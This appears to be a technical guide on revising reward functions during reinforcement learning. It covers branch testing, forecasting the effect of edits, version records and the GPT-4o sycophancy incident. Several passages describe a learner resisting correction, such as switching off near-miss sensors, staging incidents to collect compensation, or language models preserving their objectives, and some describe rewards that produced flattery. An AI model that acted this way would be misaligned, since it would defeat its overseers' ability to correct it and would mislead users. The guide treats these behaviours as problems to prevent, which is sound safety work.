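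Maximising the initial reward can lock in a preference, though it may look safer. If Bob already believes the theories when the team learns his reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep him believing them, and to win him back if he stops. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because if the system has preserved Bob's views, he will state the same preference again. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one and to continue, however unhappy he is.

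They doubt that any objective fully resolves the problem. For a team revising a reward, a reasonable default is to follow the later preference if people still hold it after reflection and it also appears among people who haven't used the system. If the change came from fatigue or the system's own persuasion, the default is to follow the earlier preference. This approach is a form of privileged reward, so it has the same drawback: someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, and no formula can make that judgment.

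### Why a learner might prevent a revision

A learner that plans far enough ahead may have reason to stop a revision altogether. Suppose the robot plans across many trips and its reward is still only for speed. If the sensors report near misses, the operator will add the near-miss penalty, and the robot will then take the service road. Under the present reward, that road is worth 0.84 per trip instead of 0.86, so the robot would lose 20 points over 1,000 trips, ignoring any discounting between trips. If it would lose fewer points by switching off the sensors, the best plan under the present reward is to switch them off. This follows from judging the future by the present reward, even if nobody programmed the robot to value its own goals.

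A learner whose returns end with each trip has no reason to influence the revision, because nothing it maximises depends on later trips. Its outputs can still unintentionally affect a retrained reward model. In experiments, some language models have acted to preserve their objectives when they had information that training would change those objectives.

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed making an agent indifferent to such a change by compensating it. If V_old is the value the agent expects without the revision and V_new is the value it expects under the new reward, the agent receives an extra reward of V_old − V_new when the revision happens. For the robot, this is 0.86 − 0.84 = 0.02 per trip. Its expected total is then the same with or without the revision, so it gains nothing by switching off the sensor.

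Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility* and found that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect people's ability to revise its reward. If running the sensor uses a little power, the robot still does better by switching it off. An indifferent agent also has no reason to build the same ability into any other program it creates.

Nor does the agent prepare for the revision. With the compensation, its total afterwards is

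V_new + (V_old − V_new) = V_old

so V_new cancels out. If the robot could save a second by wrecking the service road, it would do so, because the compensation would cover the loss after the revision. The agent plans as if the revision will never happen.

The compensation also has to be accurate. If it is 0.05 per trip instead of 0.02, the robot gains 0.03 per trip from a revision and has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by staging near misses. If it is too small, the robot again has a reason to prevent the revision. When the learner's value estimates are imperfect, the compensation will usually be too large or too small. Indifference may therefore reduce the incentive to resist, but the team still has to protect the sensors and the means of revision.

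### Who may revise the reward, and on what evidence

Only named people should be able to change the reward, and someone who didn't write the revision should approve it. The controls for doing so should be out of the learner's reach. If a customer writes that the rules have changed, that message is ordinary input, even if the customer claims to be the operator. If a language model proposes revisions, as in many rubric systems, a person should set limits on them in code and approve any change of goal. Many people should be able to stop the robot, however, because stopping it needs to happen quickly and is easy to undo.

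For each revision, the team should record:

- the old and new rewards in full, with version numbers and dates;
- who requested the revision, who approved it, and whether it was guidance, a correction or a change of goal;
- the judgements behind it, with each rater's anonymous identifier, the date, and the version of the policy that produced the outputs;
- how much each rater had used the system;
- which older comparisons the team kept, discounted or dropped, and why.

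Without dates and identifiers, the team can't later tell a change of mind from a change of panel.

The learner shouldn't choose who judges it or what its judges see. The team can draw outputs at random and mix in some from a frozen earlier policy, without telling raters which is which. It can keep messages from the learner out of the rating sessions, and collect some judgements only after the consequences are known. The team can also end each return before the next revision, so that the learner gains no return from influencing a later reward. But a short horizon doesn't remove influence that raises reward immediately, as the clickbait example shows.

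It also helps to keep a group of people who don't use the system. Suppose the operator randomly assigns customers to get messages from either the robot or a person. At first, 60% of each group prefer short messages. Six months later, 80% of the robot's customers prefer them, compared with 65% of the others. About five points of the robot group's increase would probably have happened anyway, and the other 15 came from dealing with the robot. That influence may be legitimate, since customers may have discovered that short messages are more convenient. But the operator should ask them why they prefer short messages before rewarding the robot for a preference it helped to create.

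## Testing a revision before and after it takes effect

A revised reward may train a worse policy even when everyone agrees on why the reward should change. Comparing training scores won't reliably detect this, because the revision changes how the score is calculated as well as the policy.

### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

Suppose the robot's messages average 3.0 under the old reward model. The operator retrains the model, training continues, and the average is now 5.6. This looks like a big improvement, but the new model ranks every pair of messages exactly as the old one did and simply gives each message twice the score. To see what happened to the policy, the operator can score saved messages from before and after the revision with both models:

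| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from before the revision | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Messages from after the revision | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Each row shows the change of scale, and each column shows the change in the policy. The messages have become slightly worse, but the training curve jumps from 3.0 to 5.6 because it combines the two effects. The zero point can also move, because training on preferences determines only the differences between scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

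Fixing the range of the reward doesn't solve the problem. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write video scripts, scoring them with rubrics that change during training. The number of criteria and the maximum points for each never change, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. When all eight scripts for a request fully meet a criterion, the program can replace it with a harder one. In the best version of the method, the same scripts earned on average only 82% of the points for the replacement criteria, so their reward fell.

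### Forecasting the effect before training

A team can learn something about a revision without training at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and score them with both reward models. They then calculate

expected change in a feature ≈ κ × average covariance of the feature with (new score − old score)

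where κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. The covariance is taken among answers to the same prompt. Suppose four messages to one customer have 40, 60, 80 and 100 words, and the revision changes their scores by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The covariance is 5, so training should make messages longer. If the revision added 0.2 to every score, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be no change.

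Wang and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They retrained its reward model to reward features such as headers and lists more or less. As a control, they also retrained it in the same way without changing what it rewarded, to separate the effect of the edit from that of retraining. They fixed all their forecasts before running the experiment. Across six edits, the forecasts agreed on the direction of 20 changes for every starting policy, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts also explained 82% of the response in headers, list markers and length across these edits, and 66% for three ordinary replacements of the reward model.

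This takes few resources and can catch an unwanted side effect, such as a revision for politeness that will also double the length of messages. But it can only forecast changes in features that someone thought to measure.

### Comparing two branches

The most direct test is to train with both rewards from the same point and see which policy is better:

1. **Fix an evaluation that no version of the reward uses.** For the robot, this could be a set of test routes on which people count deliveries and near misses. It should include skills that the revision isn't meant to affect.
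2. **Write down what would cancel the revision.** The operator might cancel it unless near misses fall by at least 10 per 100 trips and deliveries fall by no more than 2%. Deciding this afterwards makes it too easy to excuse a bad result.
3. **Save a complete checkpoint.** This includes the policy, any value and target networks, the replay buffer, the optimiser's averages, the random state and the position in the training data.
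4. **Train one branch with the old reward and one with the new.** Both start from the checkpoint and get the same data in the same order. If the team plans to relabel the buffer when it adopts the revision, it should do so in the new branch.
5. **Compare the branches on the fixed evaluation, and repeat the pair with other random seeds.** Suppose the new reward changes the result by 5, −1, 4 and 0 points in four pairs. The average gain is 2 points, but its standard error is about 1.5, so it could easily be chance.

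The branch with the old reward matters because the policy would have kept changing without the revision. A team that only compares results before and after a revision may credit the new reward with progress that would also have happened under the old one.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) builds this comparison into training. Language models propose new weights for a shaping reward, and the program trains a short branch with each proposal, plus one that keeps the existing weights. A fixed rule, not a language model, then compares the branches on the original task reward. The program adopts a proposal only if its branch beats the unchanged one and shows no signs of instability.

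However, picking the best of many tested proposals tends to overstate its gain. If four proposals are equally good and chance moves each result by about a point, the highest-scoring one will look about one point better than it is. A team should retest the winner with new seeds before relying on the size of its gain.

### RARE's comparison over 20 steps

Tian and colleagues tested the version of their method that uses one rubric for all requests of a given type. At the first revision for each of three types of video (2D animation, 3D or stop-motion animation, and live action), they split training into two branches with the same checkpoint, optimiser, random state and data order. One branch kept the original rubric and the other used the revised one. Both trained for 20 more steps without further revisions, and every five steps GPT-5.4 scored scripts for the test requests on twelve fixed measures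 of quality.

On a 100-point scale, the branch with the revised rubric scored an average of 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. At the end, it scored higher on all three types of video. This is good evidence that the revisions had some effect, because so little else differed between the branches.

The test is too short to show how large the effect would become. If the lead had kept growing at the same rate until the end of training, it would have passed 3 points, but in separate full runs with five revisions each, training with the shared rubric beat training with a fixed one by only 1.08 points, averaged over four seeds. The comparison also covers only one early checkpoint per type of video. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revised rubrics and scored the evaluation, so the scripts may have moved partly towards its preferences.

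The evidence is stronger for the version of RARE that revises a separate rubric for each request. It gained 3.82 points over fixed rubrics when the replacement criteria took points off for flaws in the current scripts, but only 1.98 when they rewarded desirable qualities. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced which. A majority preferred the script from the model trained with flaw-based revisions in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained with fixed rubrics in 13. Neither had a majority in the other nine.

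The same experiments show why an unchanged control is necessary. For their task, Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method of adding criteria. The model trained this way scored 70.4 on average, well above the untrained model's 63.7 but below the 72.0 of a model trained with a rubric that never changed.

### When a short test gives the wrong answer

Short branches can rank edits wrongly as well as underestimate their effects. Wang and colleagues also ranked their six edits by how much each widened or narrowed the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score of two stronger reward models. They measured every branch with the original model, which no branch trained on, to keep the gaps on the same scale. The ranking at step 25 had largely reversed by step 200, so a team that stopped after 30 steps would have chosen some of the worst edits.

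The three ordinary replacements kept their order, so a reversal isn't inevitable. The policy moved furthest from its starting point after edits that reduced the reward for headers, which the policy was already using heavily. Wang and colleagues suspect that this distance explains the reversal, but in a follow-up test, quality didn't fall as the policy moved further. They recommend tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy and recalculating the forecast at a later checkpoint.

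The result of a test also depends on how skilled the learner is at the time. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, compared rewards for a simulated robot arm by copying the learner and training each copy briefly with a different reward. While the arm still performed poorly, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for early progress. A stable winner emerged only later in training, though it appeared at an earlier stage when the copies were trained for longer. The researchers therefore repeat each comparison and change the reward only if the same candidate consistently wins by a clear margin.

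Their results also show that reporting only a learner's peak success can be misleading. Over eight seeds, training on the task reward from the start gave an average peak success of 0.215 but a final success of 0.022. Starting with an easier reward and then switching abruptly raised these to 0.389 and 0.163. Even with this better schedule, final success was less than half the peak, so the cancelling rule should use the result at the end of the branch.

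### Criteria that every output meets

Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated once every output fully meets it, since it then doesn't affect relative scores. They examined 3,336 revisions that replaced saturated criteria with flaw-based ones. In 78.2% of the revisions, the new criteria scored some of the same eight scripts differently from others. The remaining revisions either gave every script full marks again or lowered all the scores equally.

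New criteria can become saturated too. Of 846 new criteria that had left room for improvement and were still in use on the second pass through the data, all eight scripts now got full marks on 24.5%. A team can track this percentage to see how soon a revision stops being useful.

Testing a revision also requires checking whether the policy still meets the criteria that the revision removed. Tian and colleagues generated new scripts for 940 revised rubrics and scored them on the old criteria. At the end of the first pass, 86.6% of scripts met all the replaced criteria, and at the end of training 90.4% did. About one script in ten therefore failed a criterion that every script had passed when the criterion was removed. The study didn't measure how many would have failed if the criteria had stayed.

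Some of these failures may have been there all along. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scripts, 13.2% of cases appeared saturated even though one of the other scripts had lost points. With six scripts, the figure was 4.7%. Even a sample of eight can easily miss a fault. If 5% of the robot's messages contain an impossible promise, a batch of eight will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Before removing a criterion for a serious fault, the operator should check at least 60 messages, because a sample of that size would miss a fault this common only about 5% of the time.

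### A revision that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update came from a new round of training after the original model's release and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved memory and more recent data.

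Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. Adding either signal leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or a test that isolates each change, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

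Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

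The user test was a poor check on this revision. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the same kind of rating was now part of the reward. If users rate flattery highly, flattery will improve both the training score and the test result. The expert testers gave more independent evidence, though they couldn't quantify it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

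The later account announces several changes to the launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.
- Sycophancy has its own evaluation.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements will explain known limitations, even for updates that seem minor.

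### A reward whose effects spread

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Over the following months, the company's models used more and more metaphors involving goblins, gremlins and other creatures, but no evaluation failed and no training measure jumped.

Investigators found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

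The reward applied only when the model was using that personality, but the habit spread to other responses. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because examples written by earlier models went into the training data for new ones. In March 2026 the company withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

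Restoring the old reward may therefore not be enough to undo a revision. The team also has to find the outputs the policy produced under the bad reward and check whether they have entered any other model's training data.

### Finding the cause of a problem

When something goes wrong after a revision, the team should first check whether the branch with the old reward has the same problem. If it does, the revision probably isn't the cause.

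A sudden drop in success during training can be hard to interpret. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains agents to repair software. In one run with some penalties removed from the reward, success during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% in three steps. That run had no separate evaluation, so we can't tell how much of the drop would have appeared on other tasks.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) trains agents that work through a computer terminal, with a bonus for recovering from errors and checking results. The bonus changed this behaviour much more than the task performance it was meant to improve. It raised the share of attempts with a check after the last change from 49.4% to 87.3%, but agents declared the task finished in only 0.3% of attempts, and gains on unfamiliar tasks were limited.

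In *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains simulated robots to act safely, the best checkpoint came at step 30. By step 150, the robot's task completion rate had fallen to 31%. A team that saved only the final policy would have lost the better one, though this result comes from a single run evaluated on 32 tasks.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop in the training score | A new scale, a failing judge, or a real collapse of the policy | Score saved outputs with both versions. Run the fixed evaluation and read some recent outputs. |
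| Growing value error | Larger rewards, stale labels, or targets that lag behind the revision | Compare predicted returns with actual returns under the new reward, and divide the error by the spread of returns. Try resetting the value network in a separate branch. |
| Wide variation between seeds | A reward that the learner rarely finds, unstable updates, or too few test episodes | Repeat both branches with the same seeds and look at each result separately. Evaluate one saved policy several times to measure the noise in the test. |
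| Rising reward with flat evaluation | Over-optimisation, or an evaluation too easy to show improvement | Ask people to compare early and late outputs. Check which part of the reward is rising, and whether a policy known to be better scores higher on the evaluation. |
| Old skills lost | A removed or outweighed criterion, less practice, or training for too long | Test the same skills at every checkpoint in both branches. Try restoring the old criterion or adding old tasks to the training data. |

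A growing value error is especially easy to misread. If the operator doubles every reward, the correct value estimates double too. Once the learner has adapted, its error will also double, even if its relative accuracy is unchanged. Dividing the error by the spread of returns removes this effect.

### Keeping version records

None of these checks is possible if the team can't reconstruct the old reward. As well as recording who approved a revision and why, it should keep every technical detail that can change a score:

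- **Prompts:** the full text of the rubric and of the instructions to the judge. Each criterion should keep a permanent identifier, with a version number that changes whenever someone edits it.
- **Weights:** the weight of every part of the reward, including bonuses, length penalties and the KL penalty.
- **Judges:** the exact version of the judge or reward model, its settings, and the score it assigns when it can't read an output.
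- **Scaling:** any limits on the score and the constants used to standardise it.
- **Results:** the starting checkpoint, random seeds, evaluation scores and cancelling rule for each branch.
- **Generated data:** which version of the reward was in force when the policy wrote each output that the team keeps for later training.

Scaling constants are easy to overlook when comparing reward models. Wang and colleagues used the original model's constants throughout, subtracting 6.639 from every model's raw score and dividing by 2.161, so a raw score of 8.8 always became 1.0. If they had recalculated the constants for each new model, the average scaled score would have been zero each time, hiding any general rise or fall in the raw scores.

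If another company runs the judge, a version number may not be enough to detect changes, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. The operator can keep 100 old messages with their original scores and have the judge score them again every week. If the average score moves by more than it usually does between repeated scorings, the reward has changed, and the operator should pause training until someone finds out why.
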